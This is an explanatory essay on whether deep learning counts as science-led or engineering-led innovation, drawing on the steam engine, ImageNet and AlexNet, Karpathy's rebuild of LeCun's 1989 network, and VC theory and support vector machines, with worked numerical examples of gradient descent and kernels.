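# Deep learning as a test of science-led and engineering-led innovation

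## What science-led and engineering-led innovation mean

Deep learning is the method that produced today's AI systems, including chatbots, image generators and programs that predict protein shapes. Practitioners build a neural network, a function made of layers of simple units with adjustable numbers called weights. They then run a training procedure that changes the weights until the function fits a large body of data. Because its impressive results are still poorly explained, people often cite deep learning as proof that engineering can advance far ahead of science.

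What deep learning shows about innovation depends a good deal on how the two terms are defined. In science-led innovation, an explanation or theory comes first, and people derive the working technology from it. In engineering-led innovation, people reach a working technology by building, testing and adjusting, and any explanation comes later. These definitions concern the order of events, and neither implies that the work was easy or that the people who did it were uneducated.

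The best-known statement of the science-led view dates from July 1945. President Roosevelt had asked Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the US government's wartime research office, for advice on science in peacetime. In *Science, the Endless Frontier*, Bush (1945) replied that basic research, done "without thought of practical ends", sets the pace of technological progress. He argued that new products rest on new principles, which come from research in universities, where commercial pressure is weakest. The public should therefore fund university research, he said. He was certain that some fraction of investigations would prove useful, but did not claim that any particular one would. His report gave rise to the linear model. Stokes, in *Completing the Bush Model*, lists its stages as basic research, applied research, development, and production.

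### The steam engine and the fission bomb

The steam engine is the standard counterexample. In 1712 Thomas Newcomen built the first commercially successful engine with a piston and cylinder, which mine owners used to pump out water. *Why Wasn't the Steam Engine Invented Earlier?* explains that steam entered the cylinder under a piston held up by a counterweight. A spray of cold water then condensed the steam, leaving a partial vacuum, and the weight of the atmosphere, rather than the expansion of the steam, pushed the piston down.

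Steam engines improved for more than a century without a theory of heat to guide the work. By 1824 they were working mines, driving ships, forging iron and spinning cloth. Yet that year the French engineer Sadi Carnot wrote that their theory was "very little understood" and that attempts to improve them were "directed almost by chance". He wanted to know whether there was a limit to how much work any engine could obtain from heat. According to Norton (2022), in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, his answer was a general theory of the efficiency of heat engines, which founded thermodynamics.

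That theory gave engineers an upper limit on the fraction of heat an engine can turn into work, which tinkering could not. Later physicists expressed the limit as 1 − (cold temperature ÷ hot temperature), where the temperatures are those of the engine's cold sink and heat source, measured from absolute zero. For a boiler at 100 °C and surroundings at 20 °C, the limit is about 21 percent. The earliest engines converted roughly half of one percent.

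Even Carnot was influenced by caloric theory, which treated heat as a material substance and, as Yoshida notes, later proved incorrect. Ferguson, writing on the engine's origins, dates a clear understanding of its thermodynamics to around 1860. The correct explanation therefore came about a century and a half after the working machine.

The atomic bomb, by contrast, began with a scientific discovery, and nobody would have arrived at it by adjusting chemical explosives. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found signs that uranium nuclei split when neutrons strike them. Within weeks the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch had explained the result using existing knowledge of the nucleus. Each split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. Physicists could therefore see that a large enough mass of the right material might explode,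 years before anyone had such a mass.

Stokes credits basic nuclear research with the weapons that changed the course of the Pacific War, and Mills and Mills (2020) describe Hiroshima and Nagasaki as lasting images of the power of scientific discovery. The designers of the uranium bomb never tested it at full scale before its use over Hiroshima, partly because uranium was scarce and partly because they trusted their calculations.

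### Why the labels can mislead

These two cases are less clear-cut than they look because "science" has several meanings. It can mean theory, or careful measurement with or without a theory. In policy arguments, it often means publicly funded research. An invention can be science-led in one of these senses but not in another.

Ferguson thinks Newcomen's engine is a particularly poor fit for the old saying that science owes more to the steam engine than the engine owes to science. Galileo, Torricelli and Pascal had established that the atmosphere exerts pressure, and von Guericke, Huygens and Papin had looked for ways to make that pressure do work. Ferguson calls this sequence of ideas an "indispensable prerequisite" of the engine. The engine came long after the science of air pressure but long before the science of heat, so calling it engineering-led is correct only if one specifies that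 the missing explanation was the science of heat.

The history of the atomic bomb has a similar complication. Hahn and Strassmann got a surprising result from an experiment that was not meant to confirm a prediction of fission. Physicists explained the result within weeks, and the technology followed from that theory.

Official definitions leave the distinction ambiguous. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the handbook for statistics on research spending, defines basic research as "experimental or theoretical" work without a particular application in view, so a laboratory that only measures things can be doing basic research. The manual also warns that its order of basic research, applied research and experimental development does not mean that one leads to the next.

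Classifying research by who funds it gives different results again. Stokes describes how Irving Langmuir became fascinated by the surfaces of electronic components that General Electric manufactured. Nobody had seen such surfaces until they appeared in the products. Langmuir worked out their physics, won a Nobel Prize for it, and laid the basis for patents that protected the company's market for years. His explanation was fundamental science, and the next round of products depended on it. Defining science as publicly funded university research would exclude his work.

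The same distinction applies to deep learning. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace its rise to the 1980s, when the US government redirected AI research towards measurable progress on military and commercial tasks. It did this through benchmarks, which are fixed datasets and scores that researchers use to compare competing methods. Public agencies therefore shaped the field by asking for accuracy and no longer for theory. A defender of public research and somebody who thinks theory is overrated can both claim deep learning as a success without contradicting each other.

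For this reason, "science" in "science-led" means only explanation. Measurement and public money matter a great deal to the history, but they are not part of the definition.

### Four questions to ask of an invention

A single label still hides too much, and it helps to break it into four narrower questions.

| Question | Answer that counts for science-led | Answer that counts for engineering-led |
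|---|---|---|
| Where did the idea come from? | Someone derived it from a theory | Someone adapted an earlier device, followed a hunch or tried many variants |
| When did a correct explanation exist? | Before the technology worked | Afterwards, or not yet |
| Which input was scarce? | Understanding: the parts were at hand and nobody knew what to do with them | Data, computing power, materials or money: the idea was at hand and waited for them |
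| What did theory predict in advance? | A specific number or behaviour that later tests confirmed | Nothing specific: the builders found out by running it |

The question about timing has to be about a "correct" explanation because inventors nearly always have some explanation of why their device works, and a device can work well even if that explanation is false. If false explanations counted, almost every invention would be classed as science-led.

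The question about scarcity matters because a theory can exist for years before something else the technology needs becomes available. Koch and Peterson argue that this happened with deep learning, and that it took over because it could exploit large datasets and faster computers, not because of any major intellectual advance. But scarcity alone is weak evidence. The atomic bomb was science-led, even though the main shortage once physicists understood fission was of material, and producing uranium and plutonium took most of the Manhattan Project's money.

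Prediction deserves the most weight of the four. People usually write down where an idea came from after they know that it works, and they can make it seem as if the theory came first. They can't do this with a prediction recorded before the experiment. Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, draws a related distinction in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* between confirmatory research, which tests a stated prediction, and exploratory research, which starts from a working baseline and looks for improvements. Nguyen writes that successes in AI typically come from exploratory research.

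Some predictions fall between science-led and engineering-led innovation. Researchers make them by extending a regularity they have observed many times, without an explanation of why it holds. Nguyen counts this as genuine prediction, and gives the example that performance tends to improve as computing power increases. Such predictions rely on careful measurement, but they don't supply the explanation that science-led innovation requires.

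### How a neural network learns

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four components of any deep learning system: an architecture, which is the form of the function the system computes; data; a task, which in practice means a number to minimise; and a learning rule that changes the weights. Training even a single artificial neuron involves all four.

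Suppose the neuron has to predict the postage on a parcel from its weight in kilograms. The true tariff, which the neuron's designer does not know, is 1.50 euros per kilogram. The neuron multiplies the weight by one adjustable number, w, and adds another, b. If the total is negative, it outputs zero. This last rule matters in networks with many layers, because without some nonlinear step like it, the whole stack would be equivalent to a single layer.

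The neuron starts with w = 0.5 and b = 0. The training data consist of one parcel, which weighs 2 kg and costs 3 euros. The neuron outputs 0.5 × 2 + 0 = 1 euro, which is 2 euros too low. The loss is a number that measures the network's error, and training is meant to reduce it. Here the loss is the squared error, 2² = 4.

Gradient descent, the learning rule, works out how steeply the loss changes as each adjustable number changes, and moves each number a small way downhill:

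new value = old value − learning rate × slope

For this parcel the slope is −8 for w and −4 for b. With a learning rate of 0.05, w rises to 0.9 and b to 0.2. The output is now 0.9 × 2 + 0.2 = 2 euros, and the loss has fallen from 4 to 1. The next step brings the output to 2.50 euros and the loss to 0.25. Each further step halves the remaining error.

The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that the developer chooses before training. Even at this size, a bad choice can stop the training. With a rate of 0.25, the first step overshoots, raising the output to 6 euros and the loss to 9. The next step drives the total below zero, so the neuron predicts postage of 0 euros. The slope there is also zero, so training stops permanently.

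With the smaller rate, the numbers settle at w = 1.3 and b = 0.4, and the training loss goes to zero. The neuron can then be tried on test data, meaning examples that played no part in training. A 4 kg parcel costs 6 euros, and the neuron outputs 5.60. Performance on such unseen data is called generalization. Here it is decent but not perfect, because any pair of numbers with 2w + b = 3 fits the training parcel exactly. The pair w = 0, b = 3 fits it too, and would charge 3 euros for every parcel. The training data doesn't favour any of these pairs over the others, so the pair gradient descent reaches depends on where it started. Large networks can fit their training data in vastly more ways, and why they still tend to generalize well is one of the main open questions about them.

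The last ingredient is compute, the amount of calculation, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). One prediction by this neuron takes one multiplication and one addition, and an update takes a few more. Modern networks have millions to trillions of weights, and their developers repeat this cycle of prediction and update over huge amounts of data, so compute is a major cost.

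### Known equations, missing theory

Simon and colleagues stress that researchers can write down the learning rule exactly and record every weight and loss value during training. Newcomen and his successors had nothing comparable, since nobody in 1712 knew the laws that governed heat. Simon and colleagues cite steam engines as a technology that preceded its theory, and deep learning is similar in that respect. But deep learning researchers know the rules and mostly cannot work out what follows from them, because so many weights interact with one another and with data that are hard to describe simply.

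Simon and colleagues write that practitioners still train networks with methods found mainly by trial and error, and that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". Training and applying large models, they add, "remains more alchemy than science". Their paper argues that a scientific theory of deep learning is on its way. Researchers who have spent years on theory have little reason to belittle its influence so far, but people recruiting for a new research programme have a reason to make the field's present state look primitive. Nguyen, who has no such programme to promote, describes the field in much the same way, which makes the description easier to accept.

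The missing theory would have to predict the result of training without running it, as is possible in the postage example. There, each step changes w by exactly twice as much as b, because the parcel weighs 2 kg, and training must end where 2w + b = 3. Those two facts and the starting values are enough to calculate the final values, w = 1.3 and b = 0.4, before training begins. For a large language model, the only known way to find out where training ends is to run it.

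## AlexNet and the ImageNet dataset

AlexNet is a neural network that recognises objects in photographs. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered it in an image recognition contest in 2012 and beat the runner-up by about ten percentage points. Within two years almost every entrant was using the same kind of network, and many people date the deep learning boom from that result. The contest depended on photographs that another group had spent years labelling.

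### Building ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li started the ImageNet project in 2007, as a new computer science professor at Princeton. During her doctorate she had assembled Caltech 101, a set of about 9,000 pictures in 101 categories, and had seen that recognition programs did better with larger and more varied sets of examples. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, she then became obsessed with an estimate by the vision scientist Irving Biederman that the average person recognises roughly 30,000 kinds of object. She wondered whether a dataset could include every kind of object that people commonly meet. Human vision was also part of her motive. In a memoir passage reproduced in Princeton Computer Science's *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind*, she remarks on how well people recognise things after a single glimpse.

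Li took her list of objects from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, so that "German shepherd" sits under "dog" and "dog" under "mammal". George Miller, a Princeton professor and one of the founders of cognitive psychology, had started WordNet. Li dropped the verbs, the adjectives and abstract nouns such as "truth", which left about 22,000 categories.

Search engines returned thousands of pictures for each word, but only about one in ten showed the right thing, so people had to check them. Li planned to hire Princeton undergraduates, until she and her student Jia Deng calculated that the job would take more than 18 years. Li and Deng (2017) gave a version of this calculation in *Where have we been?*, a talk on the project's history. With 10,000 candidate pictures for each of 40,000 categories, and three people checking each picture at two pictures a second, the work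 comes to 600 million seconds, or 19 years for one person working nonstop.

They also considered letting software pick the pictures, but decided against it because the dataset could then only be as good as the best programs of the time. Instead they used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. This cut the labelling time to about two years, and about 49,000 workers in 167 countries took part.

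Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, explain how they got reliable labels from strangers. Workers saw the definition of an object and marked which pictures in a batch contained it. Several people judged each picture, and the number of votes it needed depended on the category. Two yes votes and no dissent made it 97 percent likely that a picture showed a cat, but only 83 percent likely that it showed a Burmese cat, so Burmese cats needed more votes. Independent checkers found 99.7 percent of the labels correct in a sample of 80 categories.

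ImageNet's first release had 3.2 million pictures in 5,247 categories, about a hundred times as many pictures as the earlier sets that most researchers used for training and testing. Deng and colleagues hoped to reach 50 million within two years but never did. By August 2014 the total was 14,197,122, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014).

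### Why colleagues doubted it

A few months into the project, a mentor told Li, "I think you've taken this idea way too far." Li has said she won none of the federal grants she applied for. Deng remembers people asking why anyone would collect images of thousands of kinds of object when programs could not yet recognise one kind well. When the team published the dataset in 2009, the conference organisers gave them a poster slot rather than a talk.

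The doubts were reasonable at the time. Most researchers believed that progress would come from better algorithms, and Li's earlier work was on learning a new category from very few pictures. Millions of examples would also have done little to improve the programs of the period, because labelled pictures trained only their final stage. These programs first turned a picture into a list of hand-designed features, and the final stage sorted the features into categories. One such feature, SIFT, describes a small patch of the picture by the directions in which its brightness changes.

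To get people to use the dataset, Li's group turned part of it into a yearly contest. In 2010 entrants received 1,261,406 labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, and their programs then guessed the contents of 150,000 new ones. The main score was top-5 error, the share of test photographs for which none of a program's five guesses was correct. Random guessing would give an error of 99.5 percent.

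A team led by the company NEC won in 2010 with an error of 28.2 percent, and a team from Xerox won in 2011 with 25.8 percent. Both fed hand-designed features into a support vector machine, a method that separates two categories by the boundary with the widest margin. Support vector machines won largely because nobody entered a deep neural network. Neural networks had done well on small problems in the early 1990s but stalled on larger images, so by 2008 many researchers had switched to methods with more elegant mathematics. The small gain in 2011 worried Li, who started to wonder whether the critics were right.

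### How AlexNet worked

Sutskever believed that neural networks would keep improving as they received more data, and ImageNet was the largest labelled set available. In 2011 he persuaded Krizhevsky, a fellow graduate student, to train a network on it. Krizhevsky already had a program for training image networks on graphics cards, and had used it on a much smaller dataset. According to the Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, he ran the training on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house, and spent the next year adjusting the network and retraining it until it beat its competitors. Hinton summarized their roles as "Ilya thought we should do it, Alex made it work".

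*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with 60 million weights in eight layers. The first five layers are convolutional. A neuron in a convolutional layer receives input from only a small patch of the picture, and the layer applies the same weights, called a filter, at every position. A neuron connected to every pixel of a picture 16 pixels square needs 256 weights, while a filter 5 pixels square needs 25, however large the picture is. A filter that detects a vertical edge in one corner also detects it everywhere else. The last three layers are fully connected, meaning that each neuron takes input from the whole previous layer, and they hold most of the weights. The final layer gives a probability for each of the 1,000 categories.

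For the nonlinear step, Krizhevsky and colleagues used the rule from the postage example, which turns negative totals into zero. A neuron with this rule is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Networks had usually used an S-shaped function, whose slope is close to zero for large totals, so the weights barely move. On a small dataset, a network with ReLUs reached a training error of 25 percent six times faster than the same network with the S-shaped function.

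The network had about 50 weights for every training picture, so it could easily have fitted the training set and failed on new photographs, a problem called overfitting. The team used two main defences:

- **Data augmentation** means making altered copies of the training pictures. They cut random patches 224 pixels square out of pictures 256 pixels square, flipped some of them left to right, and varied the colours. A cat is still a cat after these changes.
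- **Dropout** means switching off neurons at random during training. At each step, every neuron in the first two fully connected layers had a one in two chance of outputting zero, so no neuron could depend on particular others being present. This roughly doubled the number of steps that training needed.

The network did not fit in one graphics card's memory, so Krizhevsky put half of the neurons on each of two cards, which exchanged data only at certain layers. Training took five to six days.

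In the 2012 contest, the average of five such networks had an error of 16.4 percent. The runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2 percent. The Toronto team also submitted a version trained on additional ImageNet pictures, and its error of 15.3 percent is the figure people usually quote. The 16.4 percent result is the fairer comparison, because those networks trained only on the contest's data.

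### What the components contributed

Krizhevsky and colleagues tested some of their choices with ablations, experiments that remove or change one component to measure its contribution. Some of their results use top-1 error, which counts only a program's first guess.

| Change | Effect on error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two cards, against one card with half as many filters in each convolutional layer | Top-5 lower by 1.2 |
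| Scaling down a neuron's output when neurons for other filters at the same position are strongly active | Top-5 lower by 1.2 |
| Letting neighbouring regions overlap when a layer summarises its output | Top-5 lower by 0.3 |
| Varying the colours of training pictures | Top-1 lower by more than 1 |
| Removing any one of the middle convolutional layers | Top-1 higher by about 2 |
| Averaging five networks instead of using one | Top-5 lower by 1.8 |

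None of these changes comes close to the ten-point gap. Removing a layer still has a striking effect, given that each convolutional layer holds only around one percent of the weights. Depth mattered, but nobody at the time could explain why in any detail. The ablations also don't show how much of the improvement came from the design and how much from the data. Measuring that would have required training the same network on, say, a tenth of the pictures, and the team reported no such experiment.

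The scaling step in the second row is the only component they justified by analogy with real neurons, which can suppress their neighbours. Two years later, Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman at Oxford found that the step did not improve their deeper networks, and designers soon stopped using it.

Other researchers adopted the overall approach almost at once. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the vast majority of entrants in 2013 used deep convolutional networks. That year's winner, the company Clarifai, chose its designs partly by visualising what the layers of a network respond to, so looking inside a network was already useful to engineers. The winning error fell to 6.7 percent in 2014, 3.57 percent in 2015 and 2.25 percent in 2017, the contest's last year, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The researcher Andrej Karpathy had an error of 5.1 percent when he took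 the test himself.

### Cats, handwriting and video games

The idea of a convolutional network was more than thirty years old by 2012 and originated in neuroscience. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel published recordings from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Many of these cells fired when an edge or bar at a particular angle appeared in a particular place. They later found other cells that responded to a particular angle over a wider area, and suggested that each of these collected signals from many cells of the first kind.

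In 1979, Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer in Japan, built this arrangement into a neural network he called the neocognitron. Some of its layers detected patterns, and the layers between them tolerated small shifts in position. Modern convolutional networks alternate layers in the same way. But Fukushima did not train the neocognitron by gradient descent on a measured error.

In 1989, Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network to read handwritten digits from US zip codes. They used backpropagation, an efficient way of calculating how the loss changes with each weight by working backwards from the last layer. They justified the design by arguing that a network generalizes better if its structure reflects what people know about the task. A digit is still the same digit if it moves slightly to the left, so it makes sense to use the same filter across the whole image. By the mid-1990s,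 banks were using LeCun's networks to read cheques.

Attempts to apply the networks to larger, more complex pictures went badly. A network that LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 weights. AlexNet had eight layers and a thousand times as many weights, and Understanding AI finds few other differences in the architecture. Nobody in the early 1990s had a chip that could train a network of AlexNet's size, and collecting the training pictures would have been very expensive.

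The chips came from the video game industry. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, contains hundreds of small processors that work on different parts of a screen at once. In 2006 Nvidia, the leading maker, announced CUDA, a platform that let programmers use these processors for other calculations. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was thinking of weather simulation and oil exploration, not neural networks. Investors disliked the expense, and after 2009 downloads of CUDA fell for three years. GPUs suited neural networks because backpropagation splits easily into many small calculations that can run at the same time. Each of AlexNet's two cards had 512 processors, and together they trained the network hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor.

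### The dispute over credit

Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland trained convolutional networks on GPUs and won contests with them before Hinton's group did. He has campaigned for years to correct the record. Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, admits that his position looks like a conflict of interest, and argues that he should write the history anyway because he seems to know more of it than others do.

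By Schmidhuber's account, other groups had used GPUs for shallow neural networks in 2004 and for convolutional ones in 2006. In 2010 his own group set a record on a standard test of handwritten digits by training a deep network on GPUs with plain backpropagation. Many researchers had thought that this could not work unless the network was first trained without labels. In 2011 his colleague Dan Ciresan led work on a faster convolutional network, DanNet, which won four contests in a row between May 2011 and September 2012, including ones on Chinese handwriting and traffic signs. Schmidhuber calls AlexNet "similar" to DanNet. He also credits Fukushima with introducing ReLUs in 1969 and describes dropout as a version of a method that Stephen Hanson published in 1990.

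The contest dates are documented, and they show that Toronto did not revive neural networks alone. Schmidhuber's judgments about which later networks merely extended his are more debatable. DanNet's contests used narrower kinds of images than everyday photographs, and it was the ImageNet result that changed most researchers' minds.

Two groups reached similar designs within about a year of each other by running old ideas on new hardware. For the history of innovation, this overlap matters more than which group came first. It is what one would expect if a lack of suitable hardware had held the ideas back. The 2010 result also shows that explanations from the period were unreliable, since many experts had reasons to expect plain backpropagation to fail in deep networks and an experiment proved them wrong.

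### Rebuilding the network of 1989

In 2022 Karpathy estimated how much the later ideas had contributed by rebuilding LeCun's 1989 network and improving it with methods developed since.

The original had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 pictures of digits, each 16 pixels square. Training went through the pictures 23 times and took three days on a Sun workstation. The network misread 102 of 2,007 test digits, or about 5 percent. Karpathy's copy trained in about 90 seconds on the main processor of a laptop, roughly 3,000 times faster, and made 82 mistakes. The results differ partly because the original data seem to be lost, so Karpathy had to shrink digits from a later collection. He also had to guess at some details that the 1989 paper leaves unclear.

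He then made a series of changes, keeping each one as he added the next.

| Version of the network | Mistakes on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|
| Karpathy's copy of the 1989 network | 82 |
| With a modern loss function | 87 |
| With a modern version of gradient descent as well | 72 |
| With training pictures shifted by up to one pixel as well | 43 |
| With dropout and ReLUs as well | 32 |
| The 1989 copy with 50,000 training pictures and no other changes | 54 |
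| All the changes and 50,000 training pictures | 24 |

The ideas alone cut the mistakes by about 60 percent, and seven times more data alone cut them by about a third. So the result doesn't support the view that deep learning needed only bigger computers after 1989. Most of the improvement came from shifting the pictures and from dropout, which both reduce overfitting. Karpathy found that replacing the old nonlinear step with ReLUs made little difference by itself. The first two changes changed the number of mistakes by only 5 and 15, which is close to what chance could produce with a test set this small. He also watched the test score as he chose the changes, so the final numbers are probably slightly too good.

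Even the gains that seem from the table to come from ideas or data depended on compute. The version with 32 mistakes needed 80 passes through the pictures, which Karpathy estimates would have taken almost 12 days in 1989. The run with 50,000 pictures went through them 100 times. It processed 5 million pictures, counting repeats, compared with about 168,000 in the original, so it would have taken roughly three months at the old speed. Researchers find out which ideas work by trying many that don't, and Karpathy could test each idea within minutes. He also knew in advance which methods had worked for other people.

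Karpathy's experiment probably understates the value of both later ideas and later chips, because reading small digits is such an easy task. Several major inventions, such as connections that skip layers, mostly help to keep the training of very large networks stable, so they have little to offer a network with fewer than 10,000 weights. The task is also too small to make full use of modern hardware, and when Karpathy tried a data-centre GPU, it was slower than his laptop. The experiment also cannot show how any of the methods would do on photographs. Karpathy concluded that a time traveller to 1989 who had used up these improvements would eventually have needed a bigger computer.

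### Answering the four questions

The idea came mostly from earlier devices. Krizhevsky adapted a type of network that LeCun had adapted from Fukushima, then improved it by trial and error for a year. Neuroscience supplied the original layout, but Hubel and Wiesel were explaining how cats see, and their findings did not imply that a machine with this layout would recognise photographs better than other designs. ImageNet also borrowed from science, but only for its size, which came from Biederman's estimate, and its list of categories, which came from Miller's WordNet.

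**When did a correct explanation exist?** There was none in 2012. LeCun's argument about shifted digits correctly explains why convolutional layers suit pictures. It doesn't explain why a network with 50 weights per training picture did so well on new pictures, or why removing one small layer made the network so much worse. No theory yet answers such questions.

Data and compute were the scarce inputs, and both were necessary. The contest data were available in 2010 and 2011, but support vector machines made only modest progress with them. Schmidhuber's group had GPUs and convolutional networks by 2011, but its wins on narrower tasks did not persuade the field to adopt its approach. Karpathy's results suggest that ideas mattered too, since dropout and data augmentation greatly improved a network that was otherwise more than thirty years old.

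Theory predicted nothing specific in advance. Li expected more pictures to help because they had helped with Caltech 101, and Sutskever expected networks to improve with more data. Both were right, but they were extending a pattern they had seen, and neither had a theory that predicted the error rate. Even the people who built ImageNet did not foresee its main effect. In their 2017 talk, Li and Deng listed the return of neural networks under "unexpected outcomes", and added that researchers had made little use of the WordNet hierarchy on which the dataset was built.

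## Statistical learning theory and kernel methods

Unlike AlexNet, the support vector machines it beat in 2012 had a mathematical theory of when a program that learns from examples will do well on new ones. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed the theory in Moscow, and *In hindsight* (Bottou, 2013) dates their first paper on it to 1968. The theory came before support vector machines, and from the mid-1990s it gave researchers a reason to choose them over neural networks.

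### The VC dimension

A learning program picks one function from a family, such as the functions a given network can compute with different weights. If the family is flexible enough, some member will fit the training examples by luck, and its low training error will be little evidence that it will do well on new examples. Vapnik and Chervonenkis measured this flexibility by what is now called the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family's members can split into two groups in every possible way.

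The three corners of a triangle can be labelled plus or minus in eight ways, and for each of them some straight line separates the pluses from the minuses. No line can do this for the four corners of a square when one diagonally opposite pair is plus and the other is minus. Every other arrangement of four points in a plane also has at least one labelling that no line can separate, so the VC dimension of straight lines in a plane is 3.

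The theorem then limits how far test error can exceed training error. In one standard form, with VC dimension d and n training examples, every function in the family satisfies the following with probability at least 1 − δ:

test error ≤ training error + √[(d(ln(2n/d) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) ÷ n]

With δ at 0.05, for 95 percent confidence, the square root is 0.45 for straight lines and 100 examples, so the test error could be as much as 45 percentage points above the training error. With 10,000 examples, the square root is 0.06, and the gap is at most 6 points. The guarantee holds for any kind of data, provided that training and test examples come independently from the same source.

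The square root is roughly √(d/n). AlexNet had 60 million weights and about 1.2 million training pictures. The VC dimension of such a network is, if anything, larger than its number of weights, so 60 million is a conservative value for d. This gives a √(d/n) of √50, or about 7. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so even a network that guesses at random satisfies the bound. A lecturer on MIT OpenCourseWare calls such bounds "vacuous". Bringing √(d/n) down to 0.1 would take 100 examples per weight, or 6 billion labelled pictures, which is more than 400 times the size of all of ImageNet.

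A vacuous bound is compatible with both a test error of 90 percent and the much lower error that AlexNet achieved, so it does not predict failure. But anyone who wanted a guarantee before investing in a method had to look elsewhere.

### Support vector machines

By 1990 Vapnik's ideas had reached Bell Labs, where LeCun was building his digit readers. Guyon (2016) recalls in *Data Mining History* that she shared an office with Vapnik and had "heated discussions" with him about optimal margin algorithms. She had written one to improve neural networks, and he was promoting one he had invented in the 1960s. Her husband, Bernhard Boser, programmed Vapnik's version in the three months before the couple moved to Berkeley.

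Vapnik's algorithm places the boundary between two categories as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. The distance to those examples is called the margin, and the examples themselves are called support vectors. Deleting any other example would not move the boundary.

VC theory gives a reason to want a wide margin. If all the examples lie within distance R of some centre, and the boundary must keep a margin m, the VC dimension is at most about R²/m² + 1. If R = 1 and m = 0.1, the bound is 101, however many numbers describe each example. With a wide margin, a program can therefore use a very large number of features and still have a useful guarantee.

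This mattered because many problems have no straight boundary until one adds features. Suppose a drug fails at a low dose, works at a medium dose and fails at a high dose, with the doses coded as −1, 0 and 1. No single cutoff on the dose separates success from failure. If the program also receives the square of the dose, which is 1 for the failures and 0 for the success, a cutoff of 0.5 on the square separates them with the widest possible margin.

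Vapnik suggested adding products of features in this way. Guyon proposed a shortcut, the kernel trick. A kernel is a formula that compares two examples directly and gives the same result as writing out all their product features and comparing those. For doses x and z, one such kernel is (1 + xz)². Training on the three doses gives this score for a new dose x:

(1 − x)² + (1 + x)² − 2 × 1 − 1 = 2x² − 1

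The first three terms are the kernel between x and each training dose, with weights 1, 1 and −2. The program predicts failure when the score is positive, which happens for doses above about 0.71 or below about −0.71. It has found the right curve without computing a squared feature. A picture 16 pixels square has almost 10 billion products of up to five pixels, but the matching kernel needs only 256 multiplications, 256 additions and a fifth power.

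Guyon had taken the trick from a 1960s algorithm by Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoer. Vapnik resisted it at first because the three had belonged to a competing team at his institute. Boser tried it anyway, and it worked.

Training a support vector machine was also more dependable than training a neural network. In the postage example, a learning rate of 0.25 left the neuron permanently stuck, and even with the better rate the final weights depended on their starting values. A support vector machine's loss is convex, meaning that it is shaped like a single bowl, so there is one best boundary and every correct solution gives the same one.

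### Why researchers preferred them

In *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, the slides of a university course, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues write that people in the 1990s favoured support vector machines because they worked better, needed less expertise, produced repeatable results and had "much fancier theory". Hinton concedes that they were a sensible choice for the kind of data statisticians usually handle, with few measurements per example and a lot of noise. For images and speech, he objects that a support vector machine has one layer of adjustable weights on top of fixed features, so it cannot learn better features from the data.

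LeCun puts more of the blame on theory itself. In an interview with Mitchell for *Machine Learning*, a podcast on the field's history, he says that people dropped neural networks because their theory was unsatisfactory, although "the performance was there". He calls this "completely wrong methodologically". By his account neural networks became a joke, which was partly why he, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio started to say "deep learning". In 2007 the organisers of the field's main conference turned down a workshop that the three had proposed, so they held an unofficial one. When LeCun submitted a paper in 2011 on labelling every pixel in a photograph, a reviewer asked why anybody would learn features that they could design by hand.

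Hinton and LeCun both worked on neural networks while they were out of favour, but they disagree about how well the networks performed at the time. Hinton says that, apart from convolutional networks, nobody could get networks with many layers to do anything impressive beyond toy examples. If he is right, the researchers who left had practical reasons as well as a preference for theorems. LeCun's case is stronger for convolutional networks, which banks were using to read cheques while researchers were losing interest in them.

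### The bet of 1995

Meanwhile, Vapnik and Larry Jackel, who headed the research group at Bell Labs, had put the disagreement in writing as a pair of bets. Hinton describes them in *The ups and downs of back propagation*, a lecture from the same course. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would understand why big neural networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large datasets, meaning that they would have a theory with conditions and bounds. Vapnik bet that they would not, and added that if he found the theory himself, he would win anyway. He also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using big networks of that kind.

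Each man lost the bet he had proposed. Jackel had expected a theory explaining the networks by 2000, but none existed. Vapnik had expected the networks to disappear without an explanation, yet people were still using them in 2005. Neither seems to have bet that the networks would take over while the explanation was still missing.

Hinton thinks the obstacle was practical, with computers thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small. But he also says in his slides that the networks' starting weights were badly chosen. More computing power would not have fixed that problem, because somebody had to work out how to choose the weights.

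### Memorizing random labels

The people who built AlexNet hardly worried about the ratio of weights to examples. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever recalls that it "just didn't really figure much as a problem", because data augmentation would deal with it. His main doubt was whether there would be enough compute.

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed how badly the old theory fitted such networks in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*. They took a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, gave each training picture a random label, so that a frog might be labelled a truck, and trained ordinary image networks on the result. The networks learned every random label, but did no better than guessing on new pictures because the labels had nothing to do with what the pictures showed.

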